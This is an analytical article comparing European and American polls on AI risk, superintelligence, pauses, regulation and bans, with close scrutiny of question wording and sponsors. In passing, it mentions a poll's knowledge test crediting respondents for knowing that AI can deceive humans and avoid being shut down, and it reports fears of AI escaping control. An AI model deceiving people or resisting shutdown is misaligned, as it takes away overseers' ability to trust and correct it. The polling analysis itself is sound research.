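The phrase "certain systems" also makes the question easy to agree with, because one uncontrollable system would be enough to justify a yes. A French respondent could have pictured a faulty self-driving car, a chatbot that insults customers, or the French state's lack of influence over American AI companies, rather than an AI that nobody can correct or stop. The 75% is therefore a poor estimate of how many French people fear that AI as a whole will escape human control.

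### How strong is the worry?

As with extinction, people can worry about losing control of AI without thinking it likely. CeSIA's article also gives a single total for each danger, which appears to count slightly worried and very worried people equally.

The survey's policy answers suggest that many people's worry is limited. Only 42% wanted to slow AI development sharply or pause it for a time, so at least 33% of the sample feared losing control of some systems but chose neither option, which is at least 44% of those with that fear. Some of them may prefer other remedies, since nearly eight in ten respondents backed international agreements to ban the most dangerous uses and capabilities.

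CeSIA says the French are also worried about deepfakes, scams and algorithmic bias, but gives no percentages for them, so it's unclear whether loss of control is one of their greater or lesser concerns.

Answer options can greatly affect a poll's results, as an American poll on weapons shows. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), paid for by a campaign group, asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, for example to develop biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

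The American figure is 15 points below the French one, which seems odd at first. Anyone worried about AI-designed weapons must think them possible, so a question about what AI "could" do should get more agreement than one about worry. The "unsure" answers could explain the whole gap, because 79% of the Americans who answered yes or no said yes. If OpinionWay offered no "unsure" option, or few people chose it, the two publics may hardly differ.

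General questions about AI draw much less worried answers. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, surveyed 1,003 people aged 16 and over by telephone and found that 69% saw AI more as an opportunity and 27% more as a danger. These figures can't show whether Germans are less worried than the French, because someone who expects AI to improve medicine and make work easier can call it mainly an opportunity and still fear that some systems will get out of hand. Bitkom's report also covers Germans' worries about AI, so it is the first place to look for a German figure on loss of control.

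### The American question on superintelligence

From 29 September to 5 October 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults whether and how two levels of advanced AI should be developed. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results. Respondents read a description of each level before answering questions about it.

"Expert-level AI" can pursue complex goals independently and performs as well as skilled human experts on a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI", the poll's term for superintelligence, far outperforms even the best humans at nearly every mental task, such as inventing new technologies, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI systems. Respondents also read that companies including Meta and OpenAI intend to build superhuman AI, and that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn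 of extreme risks.

| How should it be developed? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | about 34% |
| Answers the pollster classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds the top two rows and reports that 64% want superhuman AI either never built or held back until there is proof that people can control it safely. That figure combines the 34% who could come to accept superintelligence if scientists convinced them that it was safe with the 30% who reject it outright. In a separate question, the same poll also found 64% support for an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

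A later American poll also suggests that outright rejection is a minority view. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which polled 1,007 likely voters that June, found that most supported measures to make AI deployment safe rather than an outright ban or no oversight.

When the question changes from expert-level to superhuman AI, the combined total rises by only 7 points, but the share answering "never" rises by 13. People evidently pay attention to how capable the AI in the question is. A poll that asks only about "advanced AI" leaves respondents to decide how capable that AI is, so its results can't be treated as views on superintelligence.

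### How far the sponsor influenced the result

The Future of Life Institute released the poll to support a campaign. It came out alongside the institute's open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). The letter's two conditions for lifting the ban are "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Transformer, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*).

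The poll's second answer closely matches the letter's first condition, and the pollster's labels for respondents, "bought in" and "not bought in", resemble the wording of its other condition. The institute was in effect measuring whether the public had given the consent that its own letter requires.

The conditional answer is also easy to choose because it doesn't mention any drawback, such as waiting longer for new medicines or letting another country develop superhuman AI first. But elsewhere in the poll, respondents rated six benefits as reasons to develop it, and 67% said that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason. The report presents these ratings before the question on how to develop the technology. If the interviews followed the same order, people had both the benefits and the risks in mind when they answered.

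Respondents rated the six risks similarly. Extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI for 66% of them, as was AI becoming impossible to control. The lowest-rated risk, a transformation of human society and values, reached 61%. If people had weighed each risk separately, the gap would probably be larger, because extinction is much worse than social change. Many probably based all six answers on their overall opinion of superhuman AI. The French figures of 75% and 78% are also close together, which may partly have the same explanation.

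Between 22% and 24% of people called each risk a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI, but some may have misunderstood the scale and meant only that the risk itself was bad. If so, the poll understates how many people object.

### Knowing about AI, expecting it and wanting it

Among respondents who scored well on the poll's test of current AI capabilities, 72% did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. The institute's summary says that people who know more about AI demand tighter safeguards, but the test itself creates part of this link. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down, and people who believe this have an obvious reason to be wary.

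The results look different when people rate their own knowledge. 36% of those who were bought in to superhuman AI claimed advanced or expert knowledge, while 55% of those who were not bought in said they had no knowledge or only a basic understanding. A European poll that sorted people by self-rated knowledge could therefore find the opposite pattern to one that tested them.

Many Americans expect superintelligence but don't want it under current conditions. In the poll, 67% thought superhuman AI would be developed, while 23% thought something would prevent it. About half expected it within five years. At least 31% must both expect it and think it should be developed only after it is proven safe, or never. Asking Europeans when superintelligence will arrive would therefore show little about whether they want it.

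### The nearest European surveys

The lack of an equivalent European survey is not very surprising, because the question is recent even in the United States. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute believed its poll was the first large public survey devoted to American attitudes to this kind of AI.

The 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public over AI, is a likely source of European views on losing control of AI or on superintelligence. It covered 10,000 people in France, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to The Digital Speaker's *60% Fear AI Love More Than Mass Unemployment*. But the foundation has instead highlighted findings about jobs, children, relationships and mental health. It also reports that people split roughly into thirds on whether AI makes them hopeful about the future.

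This emphasis fits the organisation's view of what moves people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which has two authors from Seismic, argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. A group that holds this view has less reason to pay for questions on superintelligence than one campaigning to prohibit it. With so few polls, sponsors' strategies can determine which European opinions are measured at all.

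The other multi-country surveys do not cover superintelligence. Public First's question, which Loupia reports, comes closest but refers only to "advanced AI". YouGov's nine-country survey and the Pew Research Center's telephone survey cover AI in general.

No pollster appears to have published a question in any continental European country, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, on whether people want superintelligence or would allow it only once it was proved safe. A national pollster may have asked one in Italian, Polish or Dutch without attracting notice abroad. Britain may be an exception, since the campaign group ControlAI has commissioned polls there.

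### What can be inferred without a European question

Very few French people are likely to want superintelligence as quickly as possible. Only 8% told OpinionWay that they wanted AI development in France and Europe to speed up, and people who oppose faster progress in ordinary AI probably don't want to rush to build something far more powerful. About 5% of Americans chose "as quickly as possible" in the Future of Life Institute's poll, so French and American opinion may be similar on this point.

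It is much harder to guess how many French people would answer "never" and how many "only once it is safe". The share of Americans answering "never" rose by 13 points when the description changed from expert-level to superhuman AI, more than the 10-point range between the most and least worried of Public First's six countries. A French or German pollster's choice of description could therefore affect the result more than any real difference from American opinion.

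Bitkom's figures don't show whether Germans who see AI mainly as an opportunity would welcome superintelligence. In the American poll, 83% said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, yet 57% did not support developing it under current conditions, so at least 40% of respondents held both views. Germans could also hold both views, and a general question about opportunity and danger would not reveal it.

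## Do Europeans want AI development slowed, paused or banned?

In the European countries polled, most people want governments to regulate AI even if that slows its development. It is less clear whether they also want a pause, because the detailed figures on one come from France. In September 2026, 48.3% of French adults wanted to suspend development of the most advanced models and 33.4% wanted to continue. Yet in the spring, nearly eight in ten French people had backed international bans on dangerous uses and capabilities. Support doesn't fall steadily as measures get stricter, and seems to depend more on their downsides and how much of AI they would cover.

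### Regulation, even if it slows AI

In autumn 2025, YouGov asked people in seven EU countries which of two views came closest to their own. The first was that governments should "put effective regulations in place, even if this slows down the development of AI". The second was that AI and similar new technology should "be developed freely, even if this means that the industry is less regulated". Depending on the country, 55% to 73% chose regulation and 11% to 20% chose free development.

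| Country | Regulation first | Free development first | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 73% | 16% | about 11% |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | 22% |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | about 25% |
| France, Italy, Netherlands, Poland | 59% to 73% each | 11% to 19% each | – |

English, Posthofen and colleagues give separate figures for Spain, Germany and Romania. They name Romania and Germany as the countries with the least support for regulation and the most for free development. The figures for the other four countries must therefore lie between Germany's and the pro-regulation end of YouGov's ranges, and in at least one of those four, only 11% must have chosen free development. Support for regulation was higher in Britain than in any of the seven, with 78% choosing regulation and 8% free development.

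Spain, Germany and Romania differ mostly in how many people have no opinion. Support for regulation is 18 points higher in Spain than in Romania, but support for free development is only 4 points lower. Among people who chose one or the other, 82% of Spaniards, 76% of Germans and 73% of Romanians chose regulation.

The same pattern appears within Germany, where YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,001 adults between 23 September and 1 October. Among Green voters, 76% supported regulation, compared with 52% of voters for the far-right AfD. But only 18% of AfD voters chose free development, fewer than the 24% of voters for the centre-right CDU/CSU who did, and 30% of AfD voters didn't know. German women were less likely than men to choose regulation (56% against 62%) and also less likely to choose free development (13% against 24%), so among people with a view, women were more likely than men to favour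 regulation.

Public support for regulating AI predates the alarming news of 2026. Sacchi and Buzzelli report that in spring 2024, majorities in all 11 countries they surveyed wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support was lowest in Italy and South Korea, at around 60%, and highest in the United Kingdom, at over 80%.

A rule can be even more popular when it seems to have no downside. Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (November 2026) reports that 92% of Germans want an emergency off-switch for all AI systems. Just under half fear that AI could wipe out humanity, so more than 40% want the switch without having that fear. An off-switch rule would let developers build more capable systems as fast as they like, provided that somebody can turn them off.

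### Why accepting slower AI is not support for a pause

People who choose YouGov's regulation option accept slower AI development but don't necessarily want it. The option also doesn't specify how much slower, so somebody who would accept three months of safety checks before each new model's release has to choose the same option as somebody who would halt all development for ten years.

Attitudes to AI itself support this reading. English and colleagues found that 20% of Spaniards felt negative about AI and 37% felt positive. Since 73% put regulation first, at least 53% must want rules without feeling negative about the technology. The equivalent minimum in Germany is 30%. Some of these people may still want a pause for reasons other than disliking AI.

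France offers a more direct check, because pollsters there have asked about both regulation and pace. At least 59% of the French put regulation first in autumn 2025. The following spring, 42% told OpinionWay they wanted a strong slowdown or a temporary pause. If opinion didn't change in between, at least 17% of French adults would accept slower AI development in exchange for regulation but wouldn't ask for a strong slowdown or a pause. Anyone who cites YouGov's 55% to 73% as support for slowing AI down wrongly counts these people as supporters of a slowdown.

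### A strong slowdown or a temporary pause in France

In OpinionWay's spring 2026 poll for CeSIA, only 8% of respondents wanted to speed up AI development "in France and in Europe", while 42% wanted to slow it strongly or pause it temporarily. CeSIA doesn't report those last two answers separately, so the share who wanted a pause could be anything up to 42%.

CeSIA's article leaves out what the other 50% chose. Presumably some were content with the current pace, some wanted a mild slowdown and some had no opinion. Public First's September survey for Politico allows a rough guess at the size of each group. In that survey, 33.4% of the French wanted to continue developing the most advanced models. If that group was just as large in the spring and included the 8% who wanted to speed up, about 25% of the French were content with the current pace and another 25% wanted a mild slowdown or didn't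 know.

This estimate is shaky because the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings came between the two surveys, but it suggests that the missing half were not all satisfied with how things were going. If "slow it slightly" was among the answers, OpinionWay may have found a majority for some kind of slowdown. Otherwise, people who wanted a slight slowdown had to choose between an answer that was too strong for them and no change at all.

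The reference to France and Europe could also have lowered the 42%. The companies whose leaders warn about extinction are American, so a French person frightened of what they are building could reasonably think that slowing down European firms would weaken Europe without making anybody safer.

### Suspending the most advanced models

Public First asked about something closer to a true pause. As Levy describes it, people chose between suspending the most advanced models and continuing to develop them for their benefits. In France, 48.3% chose suspension, 33.4% chose continued development and 18.3% chose neither. Suspension's lead of about 15 points is well beyond the lead's margin of error of about 4 points. The 48.3% figure has a margin of about 2 points, so true support for suspension could be just above or just below half.

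The American result was nearly the same, at 48%, but press accounts describe the question differently. The French account says people were asked about suspending only the most advanced models, while the American one says they were asked whether AI was advanced enough to justify pausing development outright. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could easily support the first and reject the second, so it would help to see Public First's questionnaire.

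Some people who see a risk of extinction from AI don't support a pause. In the same survey, 62.3% of the French saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so at least 14% of the sample saw such a risk but didn't ask for a suspension. Some of them may doubt that a pause would work, and others may have answered "moderate" without thinking that the risk called for drastic action.

In France, support for suspending the most advanced AI models differs less between parties than might be expected. A suspension was supported by 55.8% of voters for the left-wing Nouveau Front populaire, 50.6% for Emmanuel Macron's alliance, Ensemble, and 48.4% for the far-right Rassemblement national. Ensemble's voters were this supportive even though Macron had promised at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that France would accelerate. All three figures are above the national 48.3%, so support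 must be lower among non-voters and supporters of other parties combined. Many of them may have no opinion, as is often the case on AI regulation among Germans without a firm party loyalty, but Levy gives no figures for these groups.

Support for a suspension was highest among 18- to 24-year-olds, at 55.3%. YouGov's German survey included only 23 people of that age, too few to tell whether young Germans agree. Support for free development in Germany was highest among 25- to 34-year-olds (29%), so it would be a mistake to treat young people as a single bloc.

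Levy gives no figures on support for a suspension in Germany or Spain. These would be especially useful because Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely than the French to think that AI might destroy humanity. If they supported a suspension as strongly as the French, fear of extinction would probably not be the main reason for wanting one.

A separate German poll from the same month points that way, but only for a slowdown. The Protestant news agency epd reported on it under the headline *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), "large majority for a pause in AI development", but the summary below the headline describes a large majority in favour of the call to *slow* AI development. Someone who wants companies to release new models less often, but never to stop work, would support that call but not a pause.

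### Bans on dangerous uses and capabilities

In an OpinionWay poll, nearly eight in ten French respondents favoured international agreements to ban AI uses and capabilities that "threaten human life or fundamental rights" (CeSIA's translation). This ban is far more popular in France than either a suspension or a strong slowdown, even though a ban is a tougher measure than a pause.

One reason is that the question asks only about AI uses that almost anybody would oppose. A use that threatens human life sounds wrong even before respondents think of an example. The description is also broad enough to cover very different concerns. Someone worried about facial recognition at demonstrations can say yes because of fundamental rights, and someone worried about AI-designed viruses can say yes because of human life, even if neither cares much about the other's concern. And since the agreements would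 be international, people don't have to worry that France alone would give something up.

The word "capabilities" could make this demand much more radical than it seems. Banning a capability means forbidding developers to build a system that *could* do certain things, such as designing a weapon, even if nobody has asked it to, rather than just forbidding people to use AI for them. Taken literally, an international ban on capabilities that threaten human life might rule out superintelligence. Few respondents are likely to have considered this. OpinionWay's question also combines uses and capabilities, so the result can't show how many people would support banning capabilities alone.

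Large majorities also backed every regulatory measure in the survey, including compulsory independent audits, stronger legal liability for AI providers and compulsory incident reporting. CeSIA doesn't give the percentages. Because every measure had majority support, it is hard to tell from the results which one people would choose if they could have only one.

No pollster seems to have asked people in continental Europe whether they want a ban on all AI.

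### When caution means falling behind

Public First also asked the French whether they would accept their country falling behind in exchange for more responsible and safer AI. Levy reports that 42.6% would accept it and 40.2% refused to let France fall behind at all, a difference smaller than its margin of error. Among the same survey respondents, a suspension had led by about 15 points.

Support for caution fell by only about 6 points between the two questions, which is too little to show that competition destroys support for a pause. Opposition rose by about 7 points, and the difference comes from rounding and changes among the undecided. The questions also concern different policies. A person can want every leading company to stop at the same time and still refuse to let France fall behind, because a pause that applies to everybody doesn't change who is ahead. Dario Amodei's September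 proposal was for the leading companies to slow down together. The French result should worry politicians who want to slow down alone much more than those seeking an international agreement.

The French are more reluctant than the British and Canadians to let their country fall behind for the sake of safety. About 53% of respondents in the United Kingdom and Canada were willing to, roughly 10 points more than in France, and the difference is well beyond sampling error. In France, 50.3% of men refused, compared with 31% of women. It isn't clear whether the women were more willing to accept falling behind or just less decided. On YouGov's question in Germany, undecided women accounted for much of the difference between the sexes.

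Merely naming a rival doesn't seem to change people's minds. In an American *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But voters could choose the careful approach and still assume that the United States would beat China, an assumption the French question ruled out.

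English and colleagues asked Europeans whether governments should enforce rules on the largest technology companies even at the risk of annoying Donald Trump, or soften their approach to improve relations. Respondents preferred enforcement by 68% to 10% in the Netherlands, 65% to 18% in Spain, 64% to 11% in Germany, 53% to 17% in France and 53% to 15% in Italy. The margin was narrower in Romania, at 43% to 29%. Germans supported enforcement despite Trump slightly more than they supported AI regulation in general. The researchers note that Trump's unpopularity probably explains part of this, and it would be unwise to expect the same support if enforcement risked losing an AI industry.

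How much the fear of falling behind matters may depend on where people think Europe stands now. In YouGov's German survey, 45% considered European technology companies inferior to Chinese ones and 29% considered them inferior to American ones. These views could make people more anxious to catch up or make them feel that Europe has little lead to protect, but YouGov didn't ask which.

### Does the sponsor show?

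France is the best place to test this, because a campaign group, a media organisation and a polling company working without a client have all asked people there to choose between caution and speed.

| French question | Who paid | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective regulation or free development | YouGov | 59% to 73% | 11% to 19% |
| Safety, rights and ethics, or performance and innovation | CeSIA | 62% | 21% |
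| Strong slowdown or temporary pause, or acceleration | CeSIA | 42% | 8% |
| Suspend or continue the most advanced models | Politico | 48.3% | 33.4% |
| Let France fall behind for safer AI, or refuse | Politico | 42.6% | 40.2% |

CeSIA's sponsorship doesn't seem to have pushed people towards caution, since its survey results don't stand out as more cautious than YouGov's or Politico's. Its question on what should guide AI got about the same answer as YouGov's question on regulation. Fewer people chose a strong slowdown or a pause in CeSIA's survey than chose a suspension in Politico's, even though CeSIA's figure combines two policies. The September news probably explains some of that gap.

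The wording does lean towards the sponsor's view. "Safety, rights and ethics" are hard to oppose, while "performance and innovation" sounds like marketing. The Ipsos poll for Google leaned the other way, setting regulation that protects industries against advances in science and medicine. YouGov was not campaigning on the issue, but its question also leans towards regulation. It offers "effective" regulation, though actual regulation may be clumsy, and it presents the downside of free development as a "less regulated" industry, which already sounds like a fault. A government that asked about *burdensome* regulation would get different results.

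The answers a poll offers affect its results more than the adjectives in its questions. OpinionWay evidently let people choose something between a sharp slowdown and an acceleration, and half of them did. Public First apparently offered only suspending or continuing, so anyone content with the current pace had to choose the same answer as those who wanted to go faster. This is probably the main reason that only 8% chose acceleration in OpinionWay's survey, while 33.4% chose continuing in Public First's. Neither figure is wrong, but a campaigner who wants opposition to a slowdown to look small will prefer the 8%.

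CeSIA headlined its article *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* ("Only 8% of French people want to accelerate AI"). That is accurate, but so is a headline saying that most French people did not choose a strong slowdown or a pause. The article goes on to claim that everybody is united against accelerating AI development, which treats the unexplained 50% as opponents. Some of them may well have been indifferent to a slightly faster pace.

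YouGov also overstates its result, though by less. It concludes that effective regulation is a greater priority for Europeans than "encouraging development", but it didn't ask respondents to choose between the two. A Dutch respondent who wanted both strict rules and billions of euros in public investment could only have chosen regulation. More importantly, YouGov's tables show the full wording and the share who didn't know, so readers can correct the headline themselves, which CeSIA's article doesn't give them enough information to do.

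Polls by groups with a commercial interest in AI don't always have reassuring results either. Bitkom represents digital companies, yet its poll found 92% support for an off-switch, which is higher than any figure in the campaign group's article. The headline of Bitkom's summary is about Germans wanting more AI safety, though the summary adds that a majority still sees AI as more of an opportunity than a risk, which CeSIA would have had less reason to include.

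These are only the polls that sponsors chose to publish. If a campaign group paid for a survey and found that people wanted faster AI development, it might never release the results, and comparing published polls can't reveal that.

### Do Europeans want "rules, not bans"?

Tibor Dessewffy argues in Social Europe that Europeans do want AI development slowed, paused or banned. His argument starts from a survey by the polling firm Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. In continental Europe, 35% said that AI's effects on society were already negative, a smaller share than in the United States or Britain. Between 41% and 45% of Germans, French, Poles, Italians and Hungarians were neutral or undecided about AI's merits. Even so, 65% of Spaniards use a chatbot every week.

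Dessewffy concludes from this that continental Europeans see AI as useful and want guardrails around a technology they are still making up their minds about, while Britons and Americans want to restrain something they already consider harmful. Dessewffy also calls a total ban "easy to demand and bad politics to run on", because it would conflict with people's daily use of AI before the next election.

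Other polling supports the description of European opinion well. YouGov's German survey, which was independent of Mandate's, found that 38% felt neither positive nor negative about AI and 3% didn't know. Together that is 41%, the same as Dessewffy's German figure. In all seven of YouGov's countries, majorities support regulation, and in most of them AI enthusiasts outnumber opponents or roughly equal them. This also fits the first half of the slogan.

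The second half, that people don't want bans, is weaker because Dessewffy's article contains no survey figure on rules, pauses or bans. The claim is an inference from how people use AI and how they feel about it. But someone who is undecided about AI has a good reason to want a pause, since it would give everyone time to learn more.

The contrast between rules and a total ban also leaves out most of what pollsters ask about. Far more French people wanted to suspend the most advanced models than wanted to continue, which is evidence against Dessewffy's view. The slogan hardly makes sense for narrower bans, because a ban on a dangerous use is a rule. The EU's AI Act already contains several such bans, including one on social scoring, alongside requirements for systems that remain legal. Nearly eight in ten French people want more such bans at the international level.

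A defender of Dessewffy could reply that the suspension result came from an exceptional week, and that support for a pause would shrink once people noticed what they had to give up. The near tie on falling behind gives some support to the second point. But that point also applies to support for regulation. People say they would accept slower AI in return for regulation, but no European pollster has told them how much slower, or which product they would have to wait for.

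The claim that Europeans want rules and not bans fits some countries better than others. It fits Spain best, where people use AI often, positive feelings about it outnumber negative ones, and 73% support regulation. It fits France less well. YouGov found that 44% of people there expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 31% a positive one, the most sceptical result among the seven countries it polled. The French have also told a pollster that they would rather suspend the most advanced models than carry on. Germany is somewhere in between, with a large majority supporting a slowdown but feelings about AI evenly split. Hungary is one of Dessewffy's examples of an undecided public, but neither YouGov's regulation question nor Public First's survey covered it, so there are no figures to show that Hungarians want rules or that they don't want bans.

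## How do European answers compare with American ones?

Americans are more negative about AI than most continental Europeans. In 2026, 50% of Americans told the polling firm Mandate that AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. But a Pew Research Center telephone survey found Italians just as concerned as Americans, and French and American answers on extinction are almost identical.

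### General attitudes

In August 2025, YouGov asked people in nine Western countries about their overall attitude to AI. In Britain and the United States, 38% to 39% were negative and 25% were positive. Spaniards viewed AI most favorably, with 37% positive and 21% negative.

When YouGov asked whether AI would bring more benefits or more drawbacks, the countries split into two groups. In Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, 31% to 36% expected more drawbacks. In Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, only 14% to 27% did. Sampling error could easily reorder countries with similar figures, but the split itself is unlikely to be chance. There are

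$$\binom{9}{4} = 126$$

ways to pick four countries out of nine, so if all nine publics held the same views, the four English-speaking countries would take the four most pessimistic places in only about one survey in 126.

Mandate's nine-country survey found a similar divide, with Britons (46%) close to Americans. If Mandate interviewed about the same number of people in each country, the 15-point gap between Americans and continental Europeans far exceeds sampling error, but the 4-point gap between Americans and Britons barely does. As many as 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain saw AI as harmful, while similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly gave positive or neutral answers.

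Mandate's original tables do not appear to be public, so it is unclear how the firm recruited people, how it worded the question, or whether the 35% figure gives Hungary as much weight as Germany. In Social Europe, Tibor Dessewffy refers readers to a fuller summary in Hungarian on the Digital Sociology Research Centre's website.

Dessewffy claims that continental Europeans, unlike Americans, are still making up their minds. The claim is based on the large share of Europeans who gave neutral or "don't know" answers, but the article includes no American figure for comparison. YouGov's survey suggests the difference is small. Between 33% and 40% of people in each of its nine countries felt neither positive nor negative, and about 36% of Americans took neither side.

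Americans were also among the most negative about AI in two larger surveys from 2026. In Public First's 15-country poll in June, Americans and Canadians were the most negative about whether AI would make society better or worse, according to GZERO Media. Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries for Microsoft from April to July, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). In 34 of those countries, more people had positive feelings about AI than negative ones, according to Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

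In Gallup's results, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Malta all ranked near the top for worry about AI. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, said in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) that he did not yet have results for France and Germany. He called worry about AI "a uniquely Western phenomenon", and Europeans and Americans do look alike on a world scale. Stanford HAI finds both more sceptical than people in South-East Asia.

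### Pew's telephone survey

Pew asked people in spring 2025 whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Poushter and colleagues report the results and how many people had heard or read a lot about AI.

| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
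| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 45% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 34% |
| Spain | 39% | 38% | 19% | 30% |
| Poland | 37% | 42% | 15% | 34% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | 52% |
| Netherlands | 34% | 48% | 16% | 46% |
| Hungary | 33% | 47% | 18% | 38% |
| Sweden | 31% | 45% | 22% | 46% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 51% |

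France is in the middle of the nine continental countries on concern, 15 points below the United States. Most of that difference comes from the share of people who felt equally concerned and excited, which was 11 points higher in France. The share who were mainly excited was 5 points higher.

These figures don't fit YouGov's split between English-speaking and continental countries very well. Britons were 11 points less likely than Americans to be mainly concerned, and no more likely than Spaniards. Spain, the country warmest towards AI in YouGov's polling, had a larger share of concerned people than France or Germany, partly because fewer Spaniards chose the middle answer. The concerned outnumbered the excited by 20 points in Spain and France, 12 in Germany, 38 in Italy and 40 in the United States.

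### Why Italy looks so different in the two surveys

YouGov reports no separate Italian figure for overall attitudes, but at most 27% of Italians and at least 31% of Americans expected AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits. Italy and the United States tied in Pew's survey.

The two polls may well differ because of their samples, since Pew telephoned a nationally representative sample of Italians and YouGov used volunteers from its online panel. Roser (2026) excludes polls of volunteers from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* because they can be badly misleading. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's randomly recruited panel. If YouGov's panel had too many heavy internet users, that would also make Italians look keener on AI than they are.

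But YouGov also used volunteers in the United States and found more negative views than positive ones. All five random-sample surveys that Roser compares found the same there. Sampling could explain the Italian result only if YouGov's Italian panel were less typical of its country than the American panel is. That is possible, but neither survey shows it.

The interview method explains less. Italians answered by telephone, while Americans answered online or by telephone, which could distort the comparison. But Pew also telephoned people in France and Germany, where concern was 15 and 21 points lower than in Italy.

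The wording is probably the main reason. Pew asked how people felt about AI spreading further, whereas YouGov asked for their opinion of AI itself. Other answers in YouGov's survey suggest that this difference matters in Italy. Italians thought AI's effect on job security so far had been slightly positive (a net score of +6, against −56 in Britain), yet at least 45% of them expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. An Italian who is content with AI today but nervous about its future would give a positive answer to YouGov's question and a concerned one to Pew's.

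The difference can't be only that some questions were about the present and others about the future, because YouGov's question about benefits and drawbacks was also about the future. People can expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks and still be more worried than excited, for instance if they think the drawbacks will fall on them. Gallup's results show the same combination in other countries. The Dutch and the Irish are among the most worried publics, yet neither country is among the three where negative feelings outweigh positive ones.

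Putting Pew's question to YouGov's Italian panel would cheaply test whether the wording or the sample explains the difference between the two polls. The wording would explain it if about half of the panel also said they were mainly concerned, and the sample would explain it if far fewer did.

### Is AI moving too fast?

American pollsters often ask whether AI is developing too quickly. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said the pace was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

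That is almost the same as in February, when Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the shares at 63%, 19% and 2%. The alarming summer of 2026 seems to have had little effect on this answer. The comparison is rough because 16% told Pew they weren't sure, while almost everybody in the October poll gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was 75% in February and 65% in October. Some undecided people may have picked "about right" when the October poll pushed them to choose. YouGov (2026) reports that 71% said "too fast" in a poll in early May.

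Democrats and Republicans may have come to disagree more about the pace of AI. In YouGov's poll around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's October poll, the figures were about three-quarters and about half. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown between the two polls, which could have changed Republicans' minds, but the polls come from different firms, so a difference in method could also explain the wider gap.

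CBS News found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

No pollster appears to have asked continental Europeans a question that matches the American ones on the pace of AI development or on superintelligence. The nearest on pace is in OpinionWay's French survey, where 8% wanted to speed up AI development. In the AP-NORC poll, 8% of Americans thought AI was developing too slowly. But OpinionWay asked only about development in France and Europe, so a respondent who wanted to speed it up there could still think AI is moving too fast in the United States.

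The figures at the other end are even harder to compare. The 64% of Americans who said "too fast" would include people who wanted only a slight slowdown, but the 42% of French people who wanted a strong slowdown or a pause excludes them, so the lower French figure doesn't necessarily mean the French are less cautious. The German poll reported by epd is closer to the CBS result, with a large majority for slowing AI, but it asked whether people supported a specific call to slow down.

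Europeans and Americans look more alike on human control. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control, and 92% of Germans told Bitkom they wanted an emergency off-switch for AI. Neither question mentioned any drawbacks of such controls.

Many people in both the United States and France care about competition, but the polls can't show who cares more. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of Americans rated competing with China as highly important, and 40.2% of the French would not accept their country falling behind for the sake of safer AI. AP-NORC had people rate each goal separately, so an American could call both human control and competition highly important, while the French had to choose between caution and keeping up.

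### What might explain the gap in mood?

Dessewffy suggests that Americans have more reason to dislike AI, because they live with its data centres and job losses, and that Europeans use it more. Others point to alarming coverage in the American media. Some survey evidence supports the explanations based on data centres and jobs, but no survey has shown that either causes the difference.

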